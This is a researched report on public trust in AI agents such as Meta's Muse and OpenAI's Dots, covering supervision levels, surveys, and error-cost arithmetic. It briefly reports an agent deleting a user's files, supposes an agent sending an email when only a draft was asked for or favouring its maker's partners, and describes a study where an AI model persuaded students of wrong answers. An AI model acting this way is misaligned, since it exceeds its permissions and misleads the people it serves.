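# Public trust in AI agents that act without constant supervision

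## What an unsupervised AI agent is and what it means to trust one

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act on a person's behalf, for example by sending an email, paying for a flight or changing a file. A chatbot answers in conversation and leaves any action to the user. In September 2026 Meta launched a personal agent called Muse and OpenAI launched one called Dots, and both keep working while their users do other things. Public trust in such agents concerns whether people will let them act unwatched, and on what terms.

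People who are reluctant to use AI agents may simply expect mistakes, in which case more accurate agents should win them over. They may also object to something that fewer mistakes would not fix, such as an agent sending a message in their name without their approval. These objections are hard to tell apart unless the terms are defined carefully, because people use "trust" to mean a feeling, a habit or a judgement, and "error" to mean anything from a typo to a lost holiday.

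### Answering and acting

An agent differs from a chatbot in what it can change in the world. If a chatbot gives the wrong departure time for a flight, nothing happens until the person believes the answer and books, and they may well check first. An agent that makes the same mistake may already have bought the ticket. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, a study of students trying out an agent, point out that the user of a system that acts has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the result is right.

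Developers often define agents by how they work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent handling a batch of travel receipts reads each photo, extracts the amount, picks an expense category and submits the claim. Without tools, the same model could still read the receipts but could not file them. If the company's system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy.

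The two definitions cover mostly the same products but differ on borderline cases. A system that runs twenty web searches in a loop and returns a summary directs its own work, but it changes nothing unless the reader acts on the summary. For questions of trust, it is closer to a chatbot.

Agency also comes in degrees. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, reports on a 2025 symposium at Balliol College, Oxford, where speakers placed a thermostat at one end of a spectrum and a self-driving car near the other. They drew on four dimensions proposed by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: how independently a system acts, how large its effects can be, how complicated its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it covers. People accept a thermostat running unsupervised all winter because it scores low on the last three. Personal agents score higher on all of them, and the symposium's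 participants saw a trade-off because much of an agent's usefulness and much of its risk come from its independence.

Ruth is a hypothetical architect who visits clients abroad twice a month. She has given an agent access to her inbox, her calendar and a payment card, and asked it to answer email about meetings and book her trips. These tasks are ordinary for such products. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists sending email and booking travel among Muse's tasks, along with filling out forms and negotiating on the user's behalf.

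### How closely a person watches

Supervision means a person checks an agent's actions before, during or after they happen. The example below shows its four broad degrees when a client in Lisbon moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday.

| Degree of supervision | What Ruth does | What happens with the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Confirms each step in advance | The agent asks before it searches for flights, picks a seat, pays and writes to the client |
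| Approval of important actions only | Confirms the steps that spend money or reach other people | The agent finds a Thursday flight alone, then asks before paying and before replying |
| Review afterwards | Reads a record of finished work | The agent rebooks and replies; Ruth looks over both that evening |
| None | Checks nothing unless trouble reaches her | Ruth learns of the change from the boarding pass |

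Muse includes the second degree and provides the means for the third. According to Meta, it checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it keeps a full record of its past and planned actions. Fried (2026) reported from the launch of Dots, in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, that the user supplies a goal and sets limits on what the agent may do alone.

One agent can work under several degrees of supervision at once. Anthropic lets users of its Claude models mark each kind of action as always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked, so Claude might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. "Unsupervised" describes particular actions better than whole agents. In Anthropic's coding product, the user can also review, edit and approve an entire plan before work starts and still interrupt later, which doesn't fit neatly into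 any of the four rows. Ruth would approve "move the flight to Thursday, spend under €300, tell the client", and the agent would then carry out the steps.

Anthropic offers that feature because a task may take dozens of actions, and people sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. If Ruth taps "yes" without reading, she isn't really supervising. Automatic checks, in which one program checks another, also differ from human supervision. Muse runs alongside a second agent, the Sentinel, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel lets it through. That may prevent a good deal of harm, but Ruth learns nothing from it unless the Sentinel asks her a question.

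Advertising for personal agents often conflates two further properties, working in the background and acting unasked, though a user could easily want one without the other. An agent works in the background when it continues while the person is away. It acts unasked when it starts something nobody requested. If Ruth asks for a hotel, closes the app and finds a reservation an hour later, the agent has worked in the background on a job she gave it. If she is at the screen discussing hotels and the agent cancels a dentist's appointment that clashes with the trip, it has acted unasked but not in the background. An agent that reads an airline's email at three in the morning and changes the flight without being asked has done both.

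Current products let agents do plenty of work without being asked, but limit the changes they can make without approval. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and makes unprompted suggestions, which change nothing until someone accepts them. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's launch announcement, in which a Dot "looks for ways to help in the background" between requests. It does this by reading the user's connected apps with read-only tools. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the Dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved.

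Who starts the work seems to matter to people in its own right. Pochampally and colleagues cite earlier research by Adam and colleagues in which users felt more in control when they initiated the delegation, while delegation by the system could provoke resistance.

### Trust, reliance, discomfort and calibration

Trust is the willingness to risk harm from another's actions while expecting them to go well. Ruth trusts the agent with her bookings if she is willing to let it spend her money, knowing that it could spend the money badly. Reliance is actually leaving the bookings to the agent, whatever she feels about doing so. Discomfort is the unease she reports about the agent acting, which she may feel even if she firmly believes it is competent. Calibration is how closely her trust matches the agent's trustworthiness.

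A person's trust in an agent can differ from their reliance on it and their comfort with it. Ruth might trust the agent to choose her hotels but rarely rely on it, because she enjoys choosing them herself. Her brother relies on an agent every week because his employer has moved all business travel onto it, but he trusts it so little that he expects a disaster every time. After a year of faultless bookings, Ruth may both trust the agent and depend on it, yet still dislike the thought of it writing to her clients while she sleeps.

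Measuring calibration, unlike the other three, requires knowing the agent's record as well as Ruth's feelings. If she hands over everything after three easy trips, and the agent gets one in ten journeys with a connection wrong, her trust is high and badly calibrated. A neighbour who refuses to use an agent with an excellent record is also badly calibrated, but trusts it too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), cited by Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) in *The User-In-Context Framework*, called relying on a system beyond its competence *misuse* and neglecting a capable one *disuse*. They also used the term *abuse* for designers deploying automation that its users cannot effectively monitor.

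An agent that does one job well may do another badly, so calibration is best judged task by task. Users seem to form their trust that way too. The 20 computer science students whom Pochampally and colleagues observed gave their agent wide freedom to find files and plan a schedule, but wanted confirmation before it sent an email. The group was small and unusually technical, but other sensible people would probably do the same.

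The distinction between trust and reliance helps in interpreting figures on the use of personal agents. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer used it regularly. Internal Meta data from some weeks after launch, described in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million using it in some way. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of those who had created a Muse used it daily, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026).

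On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The cheapest individual plan that included them had previously cost $100. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects.

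All of these numbers are loose measures of reliance, but Zuckerberg, according to Сизов, took the popularity of connecting email and calendars to Muse as a sign that people also trust its security. They may trust it, but they may also like the convenience and give security little thought, or feel safe because Muse asks before it sends anything. People who signed up in the first six weeks are also a poor guide to those who did not.

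### What trust rests on

Two accounts of trust dominate the research, one about people and the other about machines. The first comes from the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. By this definition, supervision partly replaces trust. Ruth risks little if she approves every step, so she needs little trust in the agent then, and her trust matters most in the bottom rows of the table.

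Mayer, Davis and Schoorman held that a person's trust in someone depends on three perceived qualities:

- *Ability* is competence in the matter at hand. Ruth's agent finds the right flight and writes a clear reply.
- *Benevolence* is good will towards the person who trusts, beyond the trusted party's own gain. With software this becomes largely a question about the company. Meta intends to take a percentage of the commerce that passes through Muse, and Ruth might wonder whether that could affect which hotel she ends up in.
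- *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts. For an agent, a large part of this is staying within the permissions it has.

Pochampally and colleagues note that an agent's ability and integrity can diverge. If Ruth asks only for a draft and the agent writes an excellent letter and sends it, her complaint is about its integrity, not its ability.

John Lee and Katrina See, who study how people work with automated systems, published the second account in 2004. As Fabes and colleagues summarize it, trust in automation depends on *performance* (what the system does), *process* (how it operates) and *purpose* (why its makers built it). Ruth might judge the agent by its past bookings, whether its way of choosing flights makes sense to her, and whose interests the product serves. These criteria correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, but have the advantage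 that people can apply them without deciding whether a program can have good intentions.

Fabes and colleagues consider this account limited because researchers developed it mainly for systems with bounded tasks and outputs that are fairly easy to measure. It is easy to check whether an autopilot is holding its altitude, but Ruth may not know for weeks whether a reply to an irritated client was a good one.

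In both accounts, how well the system works is one of three considerations. Fewer mistakes are direct evidence of ability and performance. They may also reassure Ruth about the other two considerations, but only indirectly, because an agent could book every trip correctly and still favour its maker's partners or exceed its permissions.

### What an error rate leaves out

Even as a measure of performance, "error rate" is ambiguous. It can mean the share of single actions that go wrong or the share of whole tasks that go wrong, and the gap between them is large. Suppose Ruth's agent gets 1 action in 100 wrong, a trip takes 30 actions, any wrong action spoils the trip, and errors strike independently. The chance that a trip goes wrong is then

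1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

The same agent gets 99 percent of its actions right but still ruins about a quarter of Ruth's trips. To ruin only 1 trip in 100, it would have to get no more than about 1 action in 3,000 wrong.

Real agents can succeed more or less often than this arithmetic implies. An agent sees the result of each step, so it can correct a mistyped date before it pays, and the mistake doesn't harm the task. But a task can also fail even though every action succeeds, as when the agent books the cheapest flight and Ruth needed the earliest. The number of errors also depends on what counts as one. If the agent sends a client a good email that Ruth had not approved, someone grading the text would mark it correct, but Ruth might not.

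Neither rate measures how serious the mistakes are. Suppose one agent mishandles 20 tasks in 1,000, each time by filing a newsletter in the wrong folder, and another mishandles one task in 1,000 by buying a €600 non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. Most people would prefer the first agent, although its error rate is twenty times higher. The seriousness of a mistake depends on how much harm it does, whether the user can undo it, and who else sees it. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and she says it deleted files from her Mac. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions the episode among the risks of such products. An error rate would count the deletion as one failed task, the same as a misfiled newsletter.

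## What surveys show about trust in chatbots and in agents

Many people tell pollsters they trust AI chatbots, but far fewer would let an AI system act for them unchecked. Pollsters rarely measure the two in the same way, so it is easier to show that a gap exists than to say how large it is.

### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, surveys about a thousand people from around 70 countries in each round of its Global Dialogues. The sixth round, in August 2025, was about agents and had 1,032 participants. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that they trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, and trusted social media platforms, elected representatives and civil servants least. Yet around eight in ten wanted AI to ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting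 medical actions and organizing family logistics, even if that made it slower.

The exact rank of chatbots varies between the Collective Intelligence Project's publications. In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, public research institutions also rank above them. The ranking is based on how far people trust chatbots "to act in their best interests". Since most chatbots only answer questions, respondents were presumably judging whether the advice was honest and useful.

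The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 55 percent of respondents trust chatbots and 58 percent trust them more than they trust their elected representatives. The 58 percent figure seems to come from two separate answers in the fourth round. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 percent trusted elected officials to do the same. From those answers alone, the share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could be between 30 and 58 percent. Only 38 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives.

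People may trust an agent and still want it to ask before it moves money. Patients put their family doctor at the top of the list, and they still expect the doctor to ask before operating. The sixth round therefore doesn't show that people trust chatbots and distrust agents. The permission question also covered only high-stakes settings, so it doesn't show whether people want an agent to ask before it reschedules a dentist's appointment.

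Companies with an interest in agents helped develop the survey. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says the Project developed the round with an industry forum whose members include Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. The forum also held its own deliberations through Stanford that November. The companies' involvement seems unlikely to have produced a large majority in favor of slower agents.

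The high rank of chatbots is more doubtful, at least for the United States. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on a probability panel, whose members are selected at random instead of volunteering. Of the 1,090 adults NORC polled in November 2025, 5 percent had a lot of trust in information from AI and 45 percent had some. When YouGov (2026) asked about AI in general in February 2026, 58 percent of Americans trusted it little or not at all.

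Trust also rises steeply with use. NORC found that 80 percent of daily AI users had at least some trust, compared with 20 percent of people who never use AI. Most Global Dialogues participants used AI daily, which probably raised chatbots' position in the list. More recently, Gallup (2026) reports that Americans have become less positive about AI this year after two years of improving attitudes, especially young adults.

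### Independent polls on letting AI act

Americans rarely associate AI with agents. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and fewer than 1 percent mentioned agents when asked what AI first brings to mind. Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC, which have some of the best samples in American polling, have mostly asked about AI's effects and the information it gives. For example, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 20 percent of Americans think it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. The better evidence on willingness to let AI act comes from surveys that commercial polling firms ran on their own initiative.

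The most useful is an Ipsos survey of March 2026, covering 7,954 people in 15 countries who had heard of AI tools. They said whether they had used, would consider using or would not use such tools for each of 13 shopping tasks. Wilson (2026), in *Shopping with AI*, gives the results, of which these four matter most here:

| Task for the AI | Have used | Would consider | Would not use |
|---|---|---|---|
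| Research products before buying | 27% | 43% | 22% |
| Create shopping lists | 14% | 37% | 38% |
| Monitor prices and buy when they drop | 12% | 42% | 35% |
| Buy items automatically | 9% | 24% | 52% |

More than twice as many respondents refuse to let AI make automatic purchases as refuse to let it do research. Only 35 percent refuse to let it buy when a price drops, even though that also involves spending money. The likely difference is that a shopper who sets a price alert has already picked the product, so the AI decides only when to buy. Much of the resistance to automatic purchase therefore seems to be about letting AI choose the product, and less about letting it spend money.

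In this survey, more people would refuse AI help with a shopping list than would refuse to let AI buy something at a lower price, even though a list doesn't commit them to buying anything. Presumably they just don't need help with a list. "Would not use" answers therefore mix distrust with lack of interest, as they do in most other surveys.

Wilson reports that in a separate Ipsos poll of US adults in February, 15 percent said they would let AI make purchases entirely on its own. The rest wanted either to approve purchases or to set conditions on the product and its cost.

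In late June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens what they would let AI do "without any human review or oversight". About 28 percent said they would definitely or probably let it manage and answer their calls and messages, and the same share would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. Among people who use AI at least daily, 52 percent would let it negotiate for them, compared with 8 percent of those who never use it.

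CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports a similar divide among 2,500 US adults surveyed in March. They were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it doing their taxes or handling their finances.

Ipsos and YouGov asked about AI running errands for the respondent, whereas a Rutgers University team asked about AI making decisions about people. The Rutgers paper *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten of 5,154 US adults would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. Someone seeking parole can't switch the system off or choose another one. The result is evidence about power over people more than about personal agents, and it would be wrong to quote it as the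 share of Americans who would let an agent book a flight.

### Why the headline figures conflict

Companies that sell products or advice related to AI shopping have published many more surveys, and their figures vary widely. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported one by Croud, a marketing agency. Chain Store Age covered one for Visa, and Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* covered another by Quad, a marketing company. Gartner (2026), which sells research to businesses, polled 322 US consumers. The table compares their results for Americans with the Ipsos result.

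| What respondents accepted | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI buying something without approval of the individual transaction | 69% | Croud, in ConsumerAffairs |
| Trusting agents to make everyday purchases | 39% | Quad, in Russell |
| AI completing a purchase | 38% | Visa, in Chain Store Age |
| AI spending money autonomously without limits | 27% | Visa, in Chain Store Age |
| Full purchasing autonomy for AI | 15% | Ipsos, in Wilson |
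| AI making the purchase decision, in the most favourable product categories | 11% | Gartner |

All six figures could be right. People could answer "yes" to Croud's question if they would accept even one purchase by AI, while Gartner asked about letting AI make the decision itself. Someone who would let AI reorder printer paper under strict rules, but never choose the printer, would be in Croud's 69 percent and outside Gartner's 11 percent.

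Consumers' willingness to use a shopping agent depends heavily on what it may choose and pay for without their approval. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries by Accenture, a consulting firm that helps companies prepare for AI shopping. In the survey, 74 percent would let an agent carry out specific tasks, which include reordering goods and renewing subscriptions and so can already involve spending. Thirty-two percent would let it make purchase decisions, with the consumer checking its choice before approving payment. Only 9 percent would let it shop autonomously, both choosing and paying within limits they have set.

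The same publication opens with the claim that 74 percent would rather rely on their own agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. If only 9 percent would let an agent shop autonomously, most of that 74 percent can't be very keen on using an agent either. The 74 percent figure may mainly reflect how few people want a friend to shop for them.

Comparison with a person can also lower reported trust in AI. YouGov polled 2,080 UK adults in June 2026 for ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software. Digital Transactions' *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that 19 percent trusted AI agents to follow guidance in everyday purchasing, while 55 percent trusted a human expert to do so. Hardly anyone hires an expert for everyday shopping, so respondents were comparing an unfamiliar product with an idealized person. In the same survey, 43 percent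 trusted the technology to keep to spending caps they had set. A spending cap is also a kind of guidance, but trust was more than twice as high when the question named a rule that a computer can easily enforce.

ACI Worldwide draws a stronger conclusion from its poll, that 69 percent "do not trust AI, even when it follows rules they set". That would mean people distrust even an AI that obeys them perfectly. But the 69 percent seem to have given the opposite answer to the 19 percent, with the remaining 12 percent undecided. If so, they doubted that AI would follow their rules, and a reliable agent might well overcome that doubt.

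Most surveys don't define "agent", which is another source of confusion. SEON, a fraud-prevention company, published a poll of 2,026 US adults in November 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reports that 68 percent use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. A few months earlier, Rutgers found that 72 percent had ever used any major AI tool. Many of SEON's respondents were counting chatbots, unless almost everyone who has tried AI now uses an agent every week.

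SEON's other main result is more reliable because the question described a specific act. Half of the respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. They may have feared theft or a wrong purchase, or found it odd to give a card to a program. Their discomfort can't come from the agent buying something unasked, since the question specified that they had requested the purchase.

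EY, a consulting and accounting firm that advises companies on AI, asked 18,152 people in 23 markets a broader question. In EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), 16 percent had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months. EY's examples include agents that buy products (10 percent), automatic refilling of shopping carts (11 percent), banking tasks (11 percent) and self-driving vehicles (9 percent). Because the 16 percent includes robotaxi passengers as well as people whose agents answer email, it is a reasonable estimate of how many people have used some form of automation that acts, but a poor estimate of how many have a personal agent.

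Some of the willingness people report is a guess about products they have never used. Ipsos found that about one and a half times as many people would consider using AI for product research as had tried it. For automatic purchases, it was nearly three times as many, so more of the reported willingness is guesswork. Nearly all the surveys also took place before Muse and Dots appeared in September. None of the questions quoted here specifies how often the agent makes mistakes. One person may imagine an agent that never makes them and another a chatbot that once gave her a bad recipe, but the pollster records both answers as views of the same thing.

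Sponsors' interests can also affect survey results. Sumsub, which sells identity verification, commissioned a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports that 78 percent would trust agents more if the agents had a "Verified AI Agent" feature. In the Visa survey, according to Chain Store Age, 36 percent trusted AI systems backed by a bank and 28 percent trusted independent agents. Both results are plausible, but a company can get a welcome result without distorting anything, by choosing which remedies to ask about.

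Survey results that don't serve the sponsor's interests deserve more confidence. In the Blackbox survey, 77 percent of respondents preferred human approval before an agent acts, and only one in ten were fully comfortable with agents acting independently, including on financial decisions. Blackbox classed only 24 of the 1,050 respondents as skeptics, so almost all of those who wanted approval were open to the technology. The 77 percent figure is also close to the eight in ten in the Global Dialogues, although the two organizations asked different people different questions.

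The independent polls suggest that between one in seven and one in three Americans would let AI complete a purchase, negotiate or handle their correspondence on its own. Much higher figures usually come from questions in which the respondent keeps some control.

### Differences by age and country

Young people are more willing to let AI buy things, though not every survey finds a large age gap. Across the 15 countries Ipsos surveyed, 69 percent of baby boomers and 48 percent of Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, refuse automatic purchases. Practical Ecommerce (2026) reports a similar gap in Ipsos' February poll of Americans, in which 27 percent of Generation Z would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4 percent of Generation X and younger boomers. CBS News, however, found only slight differences by age across its list of tasks.

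Millennials, now roughly in their thirties and early forties, may be the generation most comfortable with an AI agent using their card but least trusting of information from AI. In SEON's survey, 34 percent of them were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 47 percent of Generation Z and 65 percent of boomers. In NORC's survey, 42 percent of adults aged 30 to 44 trusted information from AI, the lowest share of any age group, including the over-60s. The two surveys used different samples a year apart, and NORC's age groups were small, so the contrast may be due to chance.

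Answers differ more between countries than between generations. The first three columns below show the share of people in Ipsos' March survey who had used AI for each task or would consider it. The last column, from another Ipsos survey early in 2026, shows the share who trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data.

| Country | Research products | Buy when the price drops | Buy automatically | Trust with data |
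|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90% | 76% | 66% | 68% |
| India | 84% | 75% | 60% | 73% |
| Canada | 66% | 48% | 16% | 25% |
| France | 54% | 38% | 17% | 26% |
| Japan | 51% | 26% | 16% | 28% |

Openness to AI falls by 24 points in China and by 50 in Canada when the AI moves from giving advice to taking action. Canadians are much more interested than the Japanese in using AI for research, but no more interested in automatic purchases. Something that differs between countries must affect how people see an AI that acts. Trust in companies is a plausible explanation, but five countries are too few to confirm it, and those where trust is high also have more experience of AI.

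Even in the countries where the most people say they are open to AI acting for them, far fewer have let it do so. In China 21 percent had let AI buy something automatically, and in India 24 percent, compared with 2 to 4 percent in the more cautious countries, which include Canada, France and Japan. People who are open to AI agents can also want a veto, as the 77 percent in Blackbox's Chinese-speaking sample suggests. Online surveys in countries such as China and India represent internet users rather than the whole population, as EY notes about its own samples.

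EY sorts its markets into pioneers, where 24 percent have used AI that acts alone, and two more hesitant groups, where 13 and 11 percent have. The gap is partly a result of the sorting, because use of autonomous AI was one of the three measures EY combined to choose the pioneers. EY's national figures, which don't depend on this sorting, are 14 percent for Australia and 10 percent for New Zealand.

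The regional differences in the Global Dialogues are harder to use. The Collective Intelligence Project describes Asians as more trusting of AI companies and less confident in government, and Europeans as less trusting of AI companies and more confident in government. It found moderate trust in AI and a strong wish for human oversight in Africa and the Middle East, while North Americans were optimistic about innovation but skeptical about accountability. However, 31.9 percent of Asians trust AI companies, compared with about 34 percent of people worldwide in the Project's 2025 index. The figures may come from different rounds, but taken at face value they don't show that Asians trust AI companies more.

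### The same people and the same task

None of these surveys measures the same people's trust in both a chatbot and an agent doing the same task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) comes close in method. The researchers described 45 uses of AI agents to 289 US adults who had used AI before, and each person judged nine uses. For each one, respondents rated their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both, but not in an AI that only advises. The researchers note that earlier work had rarely compared trust in this way. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional matters.

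EY's survey comes closest to a direct comparison. For each of ten tasks, people chose between AI that acts autonomously, AI as an assistant, and no AI. More people chose the assistant than the autonomous AI for every task. The margin was small for redeeming discounts, at 45 to 36 percent, and large for financial investment decisions, at 53 to 14 percent. But people could choose only one option, so the figures don't show what else they would have accepted. Those who preferred an assistant for redeeming discounts, for example, may have had no objection to AI doing it autonomously.

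Other comparisons vary the AI's role while keeping the subject roughly the same. In the Rutgers survey, 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision, and fewer than 10 percent would let it decide. PwC (2026), another consulting firm, published a survey of 1,000 New Zealanders who had used AI for shopping. About 97 percent trusted its recommendations at least somewhat, but only 31 percent were comfortable with agents completing purchases. Part of that gap comes from the wording, since people who already use the recommendations would be expected to trust them at least "somewhat." Pochampally and colleagues found a gap in the same direction among their 20 students, who used a real agent and trusted it most when it made a recommendation and least when it drafted an email.

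In each of these surveys, whichever organization ran it, more people accepted AI help than AI action, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure. Its size is less certain, because the questions about action usually also involve money, other people or higher stakes, and any of these would make people more careful about a human assistant too.

An experiment could separate these causes by describing the same task, such as booking a flight to Lisbon, to three random groups. The first would read that a chatbot finds the flight and the traveller buys the ticket, the second that an agent buys it, and the third that a human assistant does. If all three descriptions gave the same price and the same record of past mistakes, a difference in trust between the first two groups would come from letting the agent buy the ticket. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of the reluctance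 is about AI and how much is about letting anyone else make the purchase.

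## Why trust in a chatbot does not carry over to an agent

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared people's willingness to consult an AI with their willingness to let it act for them. The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, first read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. They then considered six new tasks, which included making an apology, answering a hostile public comment, donating to charity and screening job candidates. For each task, they chose which adviser to consult and which to have act on their behalf, and could refuse all three in either case. They refused in 12 percent of the choices about consulting and 38 percent of the choices about acting.

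The people, the tasks and the advisers were the same both times, so none of them can explain the increase. Harm to third parties doesn't explain much of it, because participants refused to let an AI act almost as often in personal matters such as the apology (37 percent) as in decisions about other people (40 percent). But nobody actually sent an apology or gave any money away. The options also didn't include a human assistant, so some participants may have been unwilling to let anyone act for them. In most cases, participants would still have let one of the AIs act.

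People also seem to want different things from an adviser and from an agent. Park and colleagues based the advisers on each participant's answers to a questionnaire about values. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, their favourite was an adviser that used their own values to argue for the option those values did not favour. That preference disappeared when they chose an agent for the new tasks, and no adviser had a clear lead. Hearing the case for the other side is useful to someone who will make the decision themselves, but much less attractive if the AI will act on it. However, the two parts of the study also differed in that participants read the advisers' replies in the first and had to imagine them in the second.

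### What a mistake costs

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* distinguishes delegating a whole task from taking advice, because the system may also plan and carry out the actions. If a chatbot confuses a morning flight with an evening one, Ruth, the architect, can notice the mistake in the answer or on the airline's booking page before she pays. An unsupervised agent searches, chooses and pays before she reads anything. She may spot the mistake just as quickly in the confirmation, but the agent will already have bought the ticket.

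A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *c* its cost and *d* the chance that the user catches it before acting on it. The expected loss from using a chatbot for one task is

p(1 − d)c.

With an unsupervised agent the user has no chance to catch the error first, but may be able to reverse some of the damage. If *r* is the share of the harm that can be undone, the expected loss is

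pc(1 − r).

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a chatbot and an agent each make an error in 2 percent of tasks, and that an error costs $200. If the chatbot's user catches nine errors in ten, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $200, or $0.40 per task. If nothing the agent does can be undone, its expected loss is 0.02 × $200, or $4 per task. To be equally safe, the agent would have to err in 1 task in 500 instead of 1 in 50.

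Dividing one loss by the other gives (1 − *r*)/(1 − *d*), so *p* and *c* cancel out. If a company puts a better model into both its chatbot and its agent, both losses shrink, but the agent's remains ten times as large unless *d* or *r* changes.

| Assumption | Chatbot's loss per task | Agent's loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| User catches 90% of errors, nothing can be undone | $0.40 | $4.00 |
| As above, but 90% of the harm can be undone | $0.40 | $0.40 |
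| User catches 50% of errors, nothing can be undone | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| User catches 10% of errors, nothing can be undone | $3.60 | $4.00 |

A refundable ticket would therefore help Ruth as much as a tenfold improvement in the agent, as long as she notices the mistake before the refund period ends. The formula also treats a task as a single step, but an agent that takes many actions has more chances to go wrong.

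The formula leaves out the time Ruth spends checking. In the first row of the table, the chatbot saves her $3.60 in expected losses. If she values her time at $30 an hour, that is worth about seven minutes of reading and comparing. If she needs longer, the agent is the better choice despite its mistakes. Supervising an agent closely also takes time, and one software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained that it turned a person who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

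The chatbot's advantage depends mostly on *d*, and 0.9 may be far too high. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI model that had been told which answer to argue for. In the second experiment, students never learned whether an answer was right. On the question they were least sure about, the model persuaded them about nine times in ten, and it was no less persuasive when arguing for the wrong answer. That corresponds to a *d* of about 0.1, as in the last row of the table.

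Students did better on questions they knew. In the third experiment, the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Still, 38 to 48 percent of students changed their answers in the groups that conversed with the model and received no feedback.

The model had instructions to persuade, and the students were not allowed to look anything up, so ordinary chatbot users should catch more errors than the students did. Ruth can check an answer on the airline's website, but she can't look up how to handle an irritated client, and for that kind of question a chatbot may be hardly safer than an agent.

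Users can also believe they are checking an agent's work when they aren't catching much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an agent on programming tasks with planted defects. The study distinguishes between how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and fixed the defect. Of these, only finding and fixing the defect raises *d*.

### How conversation builds trust

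People respond socially to machines even when they think doing so is silly. Fabes and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which people were polite to computers that had been polite to them, even though they denied that a computer deserved politeness. Chatbots give people far more social cues to respond to than those computers did.

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) contrast trust in chatbots with trust in factory machines. A machine operator develops trust through training, certification and repeated experience of the machine's performance, and usually knows what it can't do. A chatbot's user may trust it within minutes, which they attribute to its fluent language, sense of social presence, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. They also point to the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as politeness, leads people to assume others, such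 as accuracy. In their view, people should think of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson working for the company that deploys it. The paper presents an argument rather than new data, but some of its claims can be tested.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students talked with the AI and others saw only a single line giving its answer. On the final question, where the AI was always wrong, conversation changed 42 percent of answers and the single line changed 17 percent. Students relied on the AI heavily from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that people's trust in automation rose after they talked with a chatbot, although this rise could partly reflect familiarity.

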